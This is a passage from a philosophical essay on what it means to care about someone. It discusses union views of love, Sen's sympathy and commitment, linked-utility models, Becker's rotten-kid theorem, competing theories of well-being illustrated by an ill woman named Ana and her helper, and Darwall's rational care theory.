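Marilyn Friedman (1998) tries to keep what is right in the union view without merging the lovers. She compares a couple to a federation of states, which can share an army while each runs its own schools. Lovers can likewise act together for some purposes while each remains able to act alone. This leaves three things, the two lovers and the union they form, and Friedman thinks the union exists at some times and not at others. Schmidt argues that such views easily avoid Soble's objection, which applies only to lovers who merge completely. The wife and husband still have separate interests, so her kidney can still be a gift.

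Schmidt seems right about this, but the reply lacks something that made the union view attractive. That view was meant to explain why people care about those they love, by making the beloved's good part of the lover's own. In a federation, the wife's concern for her husband is still one person's concern for another, which is the kind of concern Frankfurt and Darwall started with. The idea of a federation mainly helps explain why couples make decisions together.

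Love may not require two people to merge into a "we". Andrea Westlund points out that lovers value each other's interests, which they couldn't do if those interests had merged. She thinks a couple's joint will is always unfinished and binds them only while both accept it. Kisolo-Ssonko replies that this leaves an ordinary complaint unexplained. If a couple have agreed to go to Majorca and he backs out, she feels entitled to object, but on Westlund's view the joint plan ended when he changed his mind. Heaton and Roige Mas suggest that his promise, or her reliance on it, could justify the complaint. People have the same complaint against a plumber who doesn't turn up, even though they haven't formed a "we" with him.

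Friedman also warns that unions are often unequal. One partner's needs may get more attention than the other's, and one partner may adjust more when their long-term plans conflict. She thinks love can increase both partners' autonomy but can also increase one partner's at the other's expense. Someone who asks only what is good for "us" may not notice the inequality. For example, a couple might move house four times for the husband's career and sincerely agree each time that the move was best for the family.

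Most union theorists write about romance, and Schmidt concludes that union doesn't define even romantic love, because a mother and her newborn may be just as closely joined. The view also covers too few cases to be an account of caring in general, since Ana's helper can want her to be well without forming a union with her.

### Sen on sympathy and commitment

Economists can do without the "we" because they need only the idea that one person's welfare depends partly on another's. This is close to what Neil Delaney, a philosopher sympathetic to the union view, means by taking someone's interests as one's own. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls this dependence "sympathy". He is more interested than Hume in how feelings affect the welfare of the person who has them, and less in how they pass between people.

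Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. In his example, a woman has sympathy if learning that prisoners are tortured makes her ill, and commitment if it leaves her no worse off but she thinks torture is wrong and is prepared to do something about it. Sen defines commitment as choosing something that one expects to leave one worse off than another option would. Acting from sympathy is, in one sense, egoistic, because a person who is pained by others' pain can make herself better off by relieving it.

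Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. One boy tells his friend to choose, and the friend takes the large apple. The first boy protests that this is unfair. The friend asks which he would have taken, and he says the small one. The friend replies that he has nothing to complain about, because he got the small one. Sen remarks that the first boy would have lost nothing if he had been ready to take the small apple out of sympathy, since his friend's enjoyment would have made up for it. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, perhaps to good manners, and had hoped his friend would do the same.

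Neither sympathy nor commitment in Sen's sense is the same as caring about someone. An airline passenger whose evening is ruined by a sobbing child has sympathy, because her welfare depends on the child's, but she may only want to change seats. A judge who frees a man she despises, because the law requires it, and loses a promotion as a result has commitment, but she may not care at all what happens to him.

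Commitment is nevertheless closer to caring. Someone who cares about another person for that person's own sake is ready to help even without benefiting from it. A hospice nurse at the end of a twelve-hour shift may feel nothing and still go back to straighten a patient's pillow, and most people would call that care. Her commitment differs from the judge's because her reason for acting is the patient. Sen also allows that a committed act may happen to be best for the person who does it, as long as she would have done it anyway, so carers who enjoy their work can still act from commitment. Darwall could fairly add that if the nurse had never felt sad about any patient, we might doubt that she cared about them.

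### Two people who are glad of each other's happiness

Linked utilities put Sen's sympathy into equations. Let w1 be how well life goes for Ana's helper apart from his feelings about Ana, counting things like his sleep, pay and friends. Let w2 be the same for Ana, apart from her feelings about him. Their total welfare, U1 for the helper and U2 for Ana, also depends on each other's:

U1 = w1 + a·U2

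U2 = w2 + b·U1

The number a measures how strongly the helper's welfare depends on Ana's. If a is 0.5, each unit of Ana's welfare adds half a unit to his. The equations look circular, because his welfare depends on hers, which depends on his. But substituting the second equation into the first gives U1 = w1 + a·w2 + ab·U1, and collecting the U1 terms gives

U1 = (w1 + a·w2)/(1 − ab)

In the same way, U2 = (w2 + b·w1)/(1 − ab). Both formulas make sense as long as ab is below 1.

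Suppose the helper's own life is worth 2 and Ana's is worth 10. If only he is attached to her, with a = 0.5 and b = 0, his welfare is 2 + 5 = 7 and hers stays at 10. If she is equally attached to him, with b also 0.5, his welfare rises to about 9.3 and hers to about 14.7. Both rise because each person's welfare now adds to the other's. He is glad that she is happy, she is glad that he is glad, and so on, with each round adding less than the one before.

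*Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*, by the economist Theodore Bergstrom, presents a puzzle of this kind. Romeo and Juliet love both spaghetti and each other, and have meters on their abdomens that measure happiness. One way to trace how each person's happiness affects the other's is to let each respond to how happy the other was the day before. If the helper and Ana start at 2 and 10, they reach 7 and 11 after one day, 7.5 and 13.5 after two, and 8.75 and 13.75 after three. Their welfare eventually settles at the values the formulas give.

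The numbers grow very quickly as ab approaches 1:

| Strength of both links | ab | Helper's welfare | Ana's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 9.3 | 14.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 57.9 | 62.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 598 | 602 |

Neither of them has been given anything more. At ab = 1 there is usually no answer. Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra (2020) repeat a simple example in *Games of Love and Hate*, in which each person's welfare equals 1 plus the other's. This has no solution, because two numbers can't each be one larger than the other. If ab is greater than 1, the formulas give negative answers, and giving either person more makes both worse off on paper. But in this case the day-by-day echo grows without limit and welfare never settles at any level, so the negative answers aren't evidence about the effects of very great love.

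Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, worked out when larger groups with linked utilities have definite preferences about who should get what. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, call their condition "non-reinforcing mutual affection". For two people, it means that the product of their weights, ab, is below 1. One weight can be large if the other is small. If a mother gives her baby's welfare three times the weight of her own and the baby gives hers a weight of 0.1, ab is only 0.3.

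The link between two people's welfare doesn't have to be linear. Ray and Vohra give another example in which each person's welfare is the square root of the other's. Both can then be at 1 or both at 0, so the same couple in the same circumstances could be either happy or miserable.

With mutual links of 0.5, the echo gives the helper and Ana a combined welfare of 24, twice what they would have if they were indifferent to each other. The increase could be real, because being glad for someone is pleasant, but including it can also lead to double counting. Suppose a couple are thinking of buying a car for $10,000. Each would pay $4,000 for their own enjoyment of it and $3,000 for the other's. They shouldn't buy it, because their own enjoyment is worth only $8,000 in total, and they could spend the $10,000 on other things that would leave each of them better off. Since each wants the other to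 be well off, both should prefer those other things. Adding the $3,000 each would pay for the other's enjoyment raises the total to $14,000 and makes the car wrongly seem worth buying.

Loving an unhappy person more can make both people worse off, as Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark pointed out in 1988. Suppose zero in the equations marks the point at which life is neither good nor bad on balance, and Ana is so depressed that w2 is −10. If she is fond of her helper (b = 0.5) but he is indifferent to her, his welfare is 2 and hers is −9. If he comes to love her as much as she loves him, his welfare falls to −4, and seeing his sadness lowers hers to −12.

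### What a unit of Ana's welfare is worth

An agent with a link of 0.5 will still harm the other person whenever the agent's own gain is more than half the other's loss. The helper from the earlier example, whose welfare is 7 and who has a one-way link to Ana, might gain 0.6 by skipping a visit to sleep late, while she loses 1. His welfare would then be 2.6 + 4.5 = 7.1, so he would skip the visit. If he would gain only 0.4, his welfare would fall to 6.9 and he would go.

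That may be reasonable for small things, since a carer can sometimes put his own sleep before someone else's slight disappointment. But the formula applies equally to large things. If the helper could gain 4.1 by doing something that left Ana 8 worse off, he would end up with 7.1 again and would do it. Most people would say that a helper who ruined Ana's life whenever he gained enough from it did not care much about her, however upset he was.

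Loving him back doesn't protect Ana. If both links are 0.5 and he skips the visit for a gain of 0.6, his welfare rises from about 9.3 to 9.5 and hers falls from 14.7 to 13.7. Her affection changes the totals but not the rate at which he trades her welfare for his, because it affects only the divisor of his whole formula, 1 − ab.

Heifetz and colleagues consider two people who divide a fixed amount of one good, where each extra bit matters less the more a person has. Someone with a link of strength a wants to keep a share of 1/(1 + a). With a link of 0.5, he wants two-thirds. If he had nine-tenths, he would give some away and both people would be glad, which is an improvement on selfishness. If he had half, he would want to take more. He would want equal shares only with a link of 1.

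### Becker's selfish child

In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) applies linked utilities to family life. He defines the head of a family as someone who cares enough about all the other members to give each of them money. If the head's wife loses some income and he gains the same amount, he makes up her loss, and they both live as before. A member who loses a job gets help from the others without needing insurance. The head also considers how his habits affect the others. In one of Becker's examples, a husband reads in bed only if reading is worth more than he thinks his wife's lost sleep is worth, and he then more than compensates her.

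Becker's best-known result, the "rotten kid" theorem, concerns a child who cares only about himself. Suppose a parent supports a son and a daughter, and the son can do something that costs him $100 and earns his sister $150. If he does it, the family has $50 more. The parent wants each child to share in the gain, so the parent gives the daughter less and the son over $100 more. The son therefore comes out ahead by helping his sister.

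The son behaves as a loving brother would, but only because of his parent's gifts. He is like a landlord who mends the boiler to avoid a bigger bill. The theorem also holds only if the parent keeps giving and can adjust the gifts afterwards. If the parent died and left everything to the children in fixed shares, the son would have no reason to give up $100 for his sister, whereas a brother who cared about her would still have one.

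Becker also distinguishes caring about someone's welfare as that person sees it from caring about particular things they consume. A giver who cares about the person's own view of their welfare hands over money, while a parent who cares about what a child consumes may insist that the child spend it on education. Such conditions often have less effect than the giver hopes. Becker calculates that if a recipient already spends a fifth of his resources on the goods the giver favours, and his spending on them rises twice as fast as his income, he will cut his own spending on them by 60 cents for every dollar earmarked for them.

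How Ana's helper behaves depends on what U2 measures. If U2 measured only her blood pressure, he would be content with excellent readings even if she fell over in the bathroom.

When one person's welfare falls as another's rises, the same equations describe envy. Becker's envious person will spend his own money to make other people worse off, a form of the malice Hume discussed. Two people's welfare can therefore be strongly linked without either wishing the other well.

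### Four ways to stop minding

Suppose Ana falls ill and her welfare drops from 10 to −6. Her helper has a one-way link of 0.5, so his welfare drops from 7 to −1. If he aims to recover what he has lost, he can do it in four ways.

| What the helper does | Ana's welfare | Helper's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −6 | −1 |
| Gets her treated, at a cost to himself of 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Stops noticing, and supposes that she is well | −6 | 7 |
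| Cuts the link to zero | −6 | 2 |
| Gets her to feel well although she is still ill | −6 | 7, if he responds only to how she feels |

Only getting her treated is care. On these figures it isn't even the best choice for the helper, because ignoring her costs him nothing.

People sometimes avoid noticing another's distress. A son who finds his mother's voice on the telephone upsetting may call less often, and many of the distressed women in Batson's experiment left when they easily could, though Elaine would go on receiving shocks. In the model of Heifetz and colleagues, people act on their beliefs about how well off others are, and those beliefs have to be accurate only at equilibrium. Someone who can choose what to look at can feel better while the person whose welfare is part of his own becomes worse off.

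A surgeon who starts to think of a patient as "the hip in bed four" is weakening the link. Weakening the link brings relief only when the other person's welfare is below zero. If Ana had fallen to 4 instead of −6, the helper would also have had 4, and cutting the link would have reduced him to 2. He would have done better to replace Ana with someone happier. A person who could choose his attachments to raise his own welfare would seek out happy people and avoid those in trouble, who are usually the ones who need care.

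Changing what the other person wants or feels is the hardest of the four to recognise. A care home may sedate a resident who keeps asking to go home. A brother may persuade his sister that she never really wanted to go to university, and both may feel better afterwards. Friends who comfort a widow also change how she feels, as does a doctor who treats depression, but they are helping, because the widow and the patient are better off and not merely less troubling to others. To tell these cases apart from the sedation, one has to know what makes a person better off.

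A defender of linked utilities can reply that utility in economics can record what someone prefers rather than what he feels. The equation for U1 then means that the helper prefers outcomes in which Ana is actually well. He doesn't get what he prefers by forgetting about her, just as parents who save for their children don't get what they want by imagining that the money is in the bank. This is a good reply to the charge that he would look away, but it makes Ana's welfare something he wants rather than part of what is good for him, so the model has moved from the union view towards Frankfurt's. In *Rational Fools*, Sen complained that economists used a single ranking for a person's choices and for his welfare, which makes this difference hard to see.

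The reply does less to address the worry that the helper might change Ana. If he prefers her to be satisfied, and U2 measures how satisfied she is, he can get what he prefers by teaching her to expect very little.

A carer can also use some of these methods for the other person's sake. A nurse may put her patients out of her mind on the bus home so that she can face them again in the morning. Her motive would be clearer if someone offered her a pill that removed all her distress about a patient but did nothing for the patient. If she wanted only relief, the pill would be as good as finding a treatment, and much less work. If she cared about the patient, she might still take the pill, but she would keep looking for a treatment.

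## What a person's interests are

Suppose Ana is ill. One helper gets her treated, another persuades her that she feels fine, and either may leave her contented. We can't say which helper did her good without a view of what her good consists of. It could be pleasure, satisfied desire or a list of goods, and the choice among these views can change what a carer does.

Suppose Ana takes tablets that lower her chance of having a stroke in the next ten years from 20% to 14% (the figures are made up), but nobody has told her this. The tablets make her dizzy for the first two hours of every day, and she has given up her choir because it rehearses in the mornings. Her doctor has tried other drugs and lower doses, and nothing else works. She wants to stop taking the tablets. For years, though, her strongest wish has been to go on living in her own flat, which a stroke might make impossible.

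### Pleasure

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, measured the value of an experience mainly by its length and intensity, so a helper who agreed with him could try to calculate whether the tablets are worth taking. Over ten years, they would cause about 3,650 dizzy mornings and cut the risk of a stroke by 6 percentage points. They are therefore worth taking only if a stroke would be at least as bad as 3,650 ÷ 0.06, or about 61,000, dizzy mornings. If a stroke meant five bad years, each day of them would have to be about 33 times as bad as a dizzy morning. A helper who expected a stroke to be milder than that would cancel the refill.

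Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, is the usual objection to hedonism. Someone on the machine has whatever experiences she would most enjoy, such as writing a great novel, and doesn't know that none of it is happening. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake. Hedonism also implies that if Ana's friends have stopped calling, her helper could do her as much good by inventing cheerful messages from them as by getting them to call, provided she enjoyed the messages as much as the calls and never found out.

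Some hedonists reply that people merely dislike change, and that many who learned they were already on the machine would choose to stay. That reply doesn't apply when we compare the lives of two other people. Suppose one woman has a happy life full of friends and achievements, and a machine plays a recording of her experiences to another woman from birth, with a little extra pleasure at the end. Hedonism implies that the second woman has the better life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a better defence, based on the idea that people get more pleasure if they don't aim at it. Someone who values reading or friendship for itself becomes absorbed in it and enjoys it more, so a hedonist can explain why people believe these things are valuable in themselves, even if they aren't. This makes hedonism compatible with the common reaction to the machine, but gives no reason to think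 that the reaction is wrong.

### Getting what one wants

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. These theories easily explain what is wrong with life in the machine, because a woman who wants to write a novel doesn't write one there, even if it seems to her that she does. Many parents would rather have their child alive and believe the child was dead than have the child dead and believe the child was alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the popularity of desire theories to economics. Economists find pleasure hard to measure, but they can observe what people choose.

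If only present desires count, Ana's helper should cancel the refill. But acting on a present desire can be disastrous. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at her. He would be better off putting the gun down, so a desire theorist has to consider his desires over his whole life.

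Adding up all the satisfied desires in a life doesn't work either. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but every morning produces a very strong desire for another dose, which is always available and free. An addict would satisfy 365 strong desires a year, but few people would think this a benefit. A desire theorist can answer by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. A helper who treated Ana's desires this way might put her wish to stay in her flat above her wish to be rid of the tablets, and so keep the refill.

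Aristotle raised a more general difficulty when he wrote that desire follows opinion. People want to write a great novel because they think it would be a fine thing to do, so their wanting it can't be what makes it good. This argument is convincing for novels but less so for ordinary tastes. A man can want the window seat on a train without believing that window seats have any independent merit. The natural explanation of why he is better off there is that he wanted it, although a hedonist will say that he is better off only if he enjoys the view.

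Brent Kious (2016), in *Respect for autonomy*, argues that respecting a patient's choice doesn't require agreeing that it is best for her. His example is a person who autonomously refuses insulin for her diabetes. He accepts that forcing it on her would typically be wrong, but holds that autonomous people can be mistaken about their own good, even when it seems to depend only on their aims. If he is right, people can oppose forced treatment without accepting a desire theory, and Ana's helper can think her decision is bad for her without having decided whether he must abide by it.

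### What a better-informed Ana would want

Ana doesn't know the figures, so her desires may be a poor guide to her interests. Peter Railton proposed considering what a person would want if she knew everything relevant. In the formulation that Shemmer (2011) discusses in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for a person if and only if her fully informed self, contemplating her actual situation, would want her to want it. The words "want her to want it" are important because a fully informed Ana would have no use for a doctor's advice herself, but would want the actual Ana to seek it.

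Ana's helper can't consult this imaginary adviser, but he could get closer to the adviser's view by telling Ana the figures and introducing her to a neighbour who has had a stroke. That would be sensible on almost any theory.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the approach is unworkable. He worried partly that people can't judge some lives without living them, and that living one life can bias their judgment of the next. For example, a dizzy morning might seem trivial to someone who has spent several years on a stroke ward, but unbearable to someone who has always been in perfect health. The adviser could perhaps forget each life before starting another and remember them all at the end, but nobody knows whether a person who suddenly recalled several lifetimes could compare them sensibly.

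Connie Rosati doubted that the adviser would have any authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she argued that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Someone who had lived through every life open to Ana might have become a stranger to her, and Ana could reasonably ask why this stranger's preferences should count. Rosati also thought that the theory ties a person too closely to her present motives. A timid man may have bravery as an ideal, but an adviser built from his timid motives might tell him to stay as he is. Beaulieu (1997) replied that ideals can count among a person's motives, so the adviser would start with the man's wish to be brave as well as his timidity. This seems to answer the objection about ideals, but the adviser may still be a stranger to the person being advised.

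Shemmer adds a difficulty. The adviser can't reasonably want Ana to want something unless Ana could rationally come to want it, which limits the adviser to what she could reliably convey to Ana. If only someone who had lived without speech could know how bad it is, the fully informed Ana couldn't convey that. It would be odd if Ana's good depended on how much of it her adviser could explain.

### A list of goods

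Objective list theorists name several things that are good for people, usually including pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement. Some explain the list by saying that these things perfect human nature, while others think each item simply benefits people in its own way. A helper with such a list would notice that Ana has lost her choir, which gave her music and company. He might keep the refill and ask the choir to rehearse in the afternoon, although she asked for neither.

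The common complaint is that such a list is elitist. Suppose a hermit has no wish for friends and wouldn't enjoy them. It is hard to believe that visitors would do him good just because friendship is on the list. The best reply is to combine the theories and say that friendship benefits people only when they want or enjoy it. The hermit would then gain nothing from visitors now, but if he came to appreciate them, he would gain more than if he got the same enjoyment from counting blades of grass. A stricter theorist could accept the charge and say that an elitist theory might still be true. Neither reply implies that it is right to force company on the hermit because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still oppose all interference in their lives.

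The combined view seems the most plausible of these for a carer. It explains why invented messages from friends are worth less than real ones, and why Ana would gain nothing from a choir that bored her. The carer still has to decide what belongs on the list, with only his considered judgment to go on. Hedonists and desire theorists also rely on considered judgment to defend their theories, so this weakness isn't unique to the combined view.

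### Desires that people have adapted to bad circumstances

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has been training as a monk since he was very young. He can stay, or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of either job, so he stays. His choice is poor evidence of what would be best for him, but full information could fix this because his only problem is ignorance.

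Other people know what they are missing but have stopped wanting it, like the fox in the fable who couldn't reach the grapes and decided they were sour. A woman with a bad hip spent a year longing to walk to the market and see her friends. The longing made her miserable, so she gradually talked herself out of it, and fifteen years later she is content to sit at her window. When a surgeon offers to operate, she understands exactly what she would gain but isn't interested.

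On a theory that counts only her present desires, the operation would do very little for her. Asking what she would want with full information may not help, since she doesn't lack information, and her good shouldn't depend on how thoroughly she suppressed the wish. A hedonist can say that she would be better off if she enjoyed the market once she got there. The combined view implies this too, and also that seeing her friends is worth more than an equally pleasant afternoon at the window.

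But adaptation isn't always a loss. A violinist who loses two fingers and comes to love teaching has also adapted, and he seems to be doing well. Unlike the woman, who could walk again, he can't return to playing. A carer who distrusted every adapted desire would treat many old or disabled people's contentment as a mistake, which would be insulting and often wrong. The safer conclusion is only that more might still be done for someone who is content.

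### Desires that the carer has produced

Parfit's drug example is more worrying when someone else supplies the drug. Suppose Ana has ten equally strong wishes, five satisfied and five frustrated. If each satisfied wish adds a point and each frustrated one subtracts one, she scores 0. Her helper gets her used to a certain biscuit at eleven, a certain radio programme at noon and so on, until she has twenty new wishes that he can easily grant. When he grants them, her score rises to 20, although her five frustrated wishes are still frustrated.

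A desire theorist could count only the desires that Ana has, or used to have, regardless of which option her helper chooses. The twenty new wishes exist only if he creates them, so they add nothing. But a good piano teacher also creates desires, and so does growing up. A girl who wants to be a firefighter may later want to be a teacher and find teaching more satisfying. Under this rule, the later wish would not count if her parents could prevent it, and the rule might require them to do so.

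The rule also gives different answers at different times. Ana's future wish for the biscuit does not count before the helper begins, but it counts in full once she has it regardless of what he does next. So he could start with a plan that is bad for Ana under the rule and, by carrying it out, make the result count as good for her.

Someone with a list of goods can ask instead whether the things Ana has come to want are worth wanting. This is closer to how people judge teachers, whom they don't usually blame for making a pupil love music. Her helper's reasons for encouraging a desire are also useful evidence. If all of Ana's new wishes are easy for him to satisfy, or only he can satisfy them, he probably didn't encourage them for her sake.

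### What one should want for someone's sake

None of these theories mentions carers, but Darwall's rational care theory begins with them. It defines what is good for a person as "something one should desire for him for his sake", insofar as one cares for him. So keeping the refill is good for Ana if and only if anyone who cared about her ought to want it for her sake. Because the test is what a carer ought to want, neither her own wishes nor her helper's, however fond of her he is, settle whether keeping it is good for her.

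This is a theory of what "good for" means, so it doesn't by itself determine whether to prefer pleasure or friendship. A hedonist could accept it and add that pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for anyone's sake. Darwall illustrates this with a novelist who happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Two of the novelist's friends might agree on every fact about his mood and his sales but disagree about whether the belief is good for him. Darwall can't see what they could be disagreeing about except whether to want him, for his sake, to have the belief.

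Darwall thinks many philosophers get things almost backwards when they assume that a person's welfare gives him a reason to act simply because it is his own, and that other people need some further reason to care about it. A man who loathes himself may avoid things precisely because they would benefit him. He isn't contradicting himself, so it can't be true by definition that his good gives him a reason to pursue it.

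According to Darwall, it is true by definition that anyone who cares about this man ought to be guided by his good. Darwall compares this with having a goal. A woman determined to catch the nine o'clock train must either leave home in time or give up the goal, and someone who cares about a man but ignores his welfare is inconsistent in a similar way.

As with the estranged brother, Darwall bases the reason to help the man on his worth, so the reason remains even when someone stops caring about him. If the man is worth caring about, everyone has a reason to want him to do well, including the man himself and people who have never thought about him. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral because they don't depend on who is acting. On this view, Ana, her helper and a stranger all have the same reason to want her dizziness to stop. Raz (2006), in *Darwall on Rational Care*, disagreed with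 Darwall about other matters but shared the central idea that a person's well-being is worth pursuing because people are valuable in themselves.

Darwall accepts that if people can sensibly care about a species or a valley for its own sake, then it has a welfare, even though it has no desires. Anyone who finds it absurd that something could be good for a valley has to say that nature lovers care about it in some other way.

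### Appreciating things of worth

On the separate question of which lives are best, Darwall follows Aristotle in holding that people benefit most from activities in which they appreciate things of real worth. His example is listening with full attention to Samuel Barber's *Knoxville: Summer of 1915*. The listener benefits from appreciating the music's beauty, but the music isn't beautiful only for her. Someone who merely knew on good authority that the piece was beautiful would miss most of the benefit. Similarly, parents often call raising their children one of the most satisfying things they have done, and Darwall thinks this is partly because it makes them vividly aware of how much their children matter.

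He supports this view by asking what he would wish for his own children. He would want their lives both to be valuable and to seem valuable to them. Either may do some good without the other, but he thinks the two together do far more. He can therefore explain what is wrong with the experience machine, where a woman only seems to write her novel. He also comes close to the view that friendship benefits people only when they appreciate it.

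Darwall's claim covers less than a carer needs. Relief from dizziness is plainly good for Ana, but it would be strained to say that it is good because it lets her appreciate something. A person could also see the worth of his work without enjoying it, like a doctor who knows that his clinic saves lives but dreads every day there. Most people who cared about the doctor would want him to enjoy his work as well, so Darwall's own definition gives them a good argument for counting enjoyment among the things that are good for the doctor.

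### Whether care can come first

If caring about Ana means wanting what is good for her, then Darwall's definition is circular, because it defines what is good for her as what people who want what is good for her ought to want. Rosati made this objection, and Hurka (2020), in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, agrees that the definition seems circular.

Darwall relies here on his claim that care is a natural kind and needs no definition. He compares it to water, which people could talk about and use in explanations without a definition for thousands of years before anyone knew its chemistry.

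Darwall's critics can still object that his account is circular if caring about someone means, in part, wanting her to do well. If it doesn't mean that, we should be able to imagine a man who cares deeply about his sister but has no wish, even in the back of his mind, for her to come to no harm. This seems as impossible as a married bachelor. Darwall could reply that the connection is necessary without being part of the definition, just as water is necessarily H₂O although nobody could have learned this from the word. But unlike the composition of water, the fact that people who care about others want them to do well didn't have to be discovered.

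The circularity objection is strong if Darwall aims to explain welfare in terms of something simpler, but weaker if he claims that neither care nor welfare can be understood without the other. In that case the theory could still be informative. It would imply, for instance, that a person's good gives reasons to everyone who cares about her, which someone could understand and still deny.

A different objection is that Darwall has the explanation backwards. Ana's helper wants her dizziness to stop because it is bad for her. That sounds more natural than the rational care theory's explanation, on which the dizziness is bad for her because people who care about her ought to want it to stop.

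Darwall considers this objection by comparing welfare with truth. People ought to believe what is true, but nobody should define truth as what people ought to believe, because whether something is true doesn't depend on what they ought to do. Two people who agree that it is raining can't disagree about whether that is true. But the novelist's two friends agree on all the facts and still disagree about his welfare. Darwall concludes that welfare, unlike truth, is a concept about what people ought to want, and that no other concept of this sort fits it better.

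The argument shows that "good for" is an evaluative term, but not that it means what Darwall says. "A good outcome" is also evaluative, and that an outcome would be good can still explain why someone ought to bring it about. In the same way, the fact that something is good for Ana might explain why her helper ought to want it.

Darwall's best response may be that "because it is bad for her" summarizes the helper's reasons. If someone asks the helper to say more, he will say that Ana can't stand up without gripping a chair, that she feels sick and that she misses her choir. Saying that the dizziness is bad for her adds only that these facts are good reasons for someone who cares about her. This makes the backwards order much less strange, though a hedonist or a list theorist could use the same defence.

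### The exchange of 2006

In 2006, Fred Feldman, Thomas Hurka and Rosati discussed Darwall's book in *Philosophical Studies*, and James Griffin, Joseph Raz and Susan Wolf discussed it in *Utilitas*. Darwall answered them the same year in *Reply to Feldman, Hurka, and Rosati* and *Reply to Griffin, Raz, and Wolf*. Besides the charge of circularity, two questions from these discussions are especially relevant to carers.

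Griffin (2006), in *Darwall on Welfare as Rational Care*, was unsure whether "welfare", "interest", "benefit" and "well-being" all mean the same thing, as Darwall assumes. His doubt has some merit. A solicitor can protect Ana's interests by checking her lease, but it would be odd to say an hour of Barber is in her interest, though it may be one of the best hours of her week. If these are different ideas, a helper could faithfully look after her interests for years and still neglect much of what makes her life good.

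In *The role of well-being*, Raz (2004) described well-being as the wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals, and examined the suggestion that to care about people is to care about their well-being. Darwall's definition of welfare depends on a similar claim. If someone who cares about a person should sometimes want things for her sake that don't improve her welfare, then the definition is too broad.

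*A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) gives an example suggesting that we can want something for a person's sake even if it makes her worse off. A father tells his grown-up child that she is obviously doing very well out of a life of villainy, but that he wants her to be a good person, for her sake, even at the expense of her welfare. Darwall can reply that if it makes sense to want goodness for her sake, then goodness is part of her welfare and the father has misdescribed his wish. But the father doesn't seem to be contradicting himself. Darwall relied on the same kind of evidence when he argued that the self-loathing man was mistaken but not incoherent, so he can't easily dismiss it here.

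Hurka's more recent argument would make the search for a definition unnecessary. He thinks that moral theory needs only the idea of something's being good. A utilitarian could say that we ought to promote what is good, that only what is good for individuals is good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. But the step about individuals seems to add nothing, since she could leave it out, say that pleasure is good, and reach the same conclusion.

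That may be true for someone trying to make the world as good as possible. A person deciding whether to donate a kidney to a stranger has more use for the distinction, because she can think the donation would be very good and still want to know what she would lose by it. Hurka allows people to call something good for a person if it is good, is a state of that person, and is good because, say, it gives her pleasure. This might be all a carer needs, but he still has to distinguish the goods in Ana's life from all the other good he could do.

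### Wanting something for one's own sake

Barrett uses the idea of wanting something for someone's sake to repair the desire theory. People want many things that seem to have nothing to do with their own welfare. In Parfit's example, you meet a stranger on a train and come to want her to recover from an illness. She recovers, but you never hear of it. A simple desire theory implies that her recovery made your life better. It also implies that a woman who most wants to give her savings to charity isn't making a sacrifice by doing so.

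Philosophers usually describe a desire by saying who has it, what they want and how strongly they want it. Barrett adds a fourth element, the target, which is the person for whose sake one has the desire. A father may want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and the desire can be equally strong in both cases. Barrett thinks this difference is a basic psychological fact that needs no further explanation. He proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it for her own sake.

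The stranger's recovery doesn't benefit you, because you wanted it for her sake. The woman who gives away her savings gives up things she wanted for herself, so she has made a sacrifice. In close relationships, we can want another person's good for our own sake too. For example, a parent who says "please wear a helmet for me" wants the child to be safe partly for the parent's sake, so on Barrett's theory the parent is better off if the child is safe. One objection is that a person might, for no reason, want a stranger to be cured for the person's own sake. Barrett replies that this would be a pointless desire, like wanting exactly 92 friends, and that every desire theorist already needs a way to handle pointless desires.

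Barrett also has a better answer than Darwall to the charge of circularity. He treats wanting something for a person's sake as a fact about someone's mind, whether or not the thing is good for that person. His example of the father shows that one can want something for a person's sake without believing it will improve her welfare.

The problem with relying on actual desires is clearest in the case of the depressed man who admitted that an evening with friends would be better for him but asked why that should matter. He may want nothing for his own sake, because he doesn't think he is worth it. On Barrett's theory, the evening would then not be good for him, and he would be wrong to think it was. Barrett leaves room for a rule that counts only rational or informed desires, which might help if the man's low opinion of himself is irrational. On Darwall's theory, what the man wants for himself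 doesn't settle what is good for him, because his friends can see that he is worth caring about even when he can't.

Barrett's theory has the same trouble with the woman who no longer wants a new hip, and with the twenty small wishes that Ana's helper taught her to have for her own sake. But its fourth element is useful to a carer who accepts some other theory. If Ana wants to stop the tablets because she is tired of being dizzy, she wants it for her own sake, and her helper can look for other ways to make her mornings better. If she wants to stop them to save the money for her grandson, better mornings won't give her what she wants.

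## How much a carer should defer to the person's own will

Ana's helper may know that the tablets are good for her on balance, and that she wants to stop taking them because she is tired of being dizzy. He still has to decide whether to cancel the refill. If he cares only about her welfare, her wish to stop is one more fact about her welfare, and he can weigh it against the risk of a stroke. Many people would say he shouldn't weigh her wish at all, because the decision is hers.

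### Giving Bob what he wants

Groll imagines a doctor who decides not to operate on Bob, the competent stroke patient who refused a feeding tube, because she has weighed his refusal with everything else that affects his welfare and found that it makes the difference. When she tells Bob that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it, he can fairly answer that it was never her decision.

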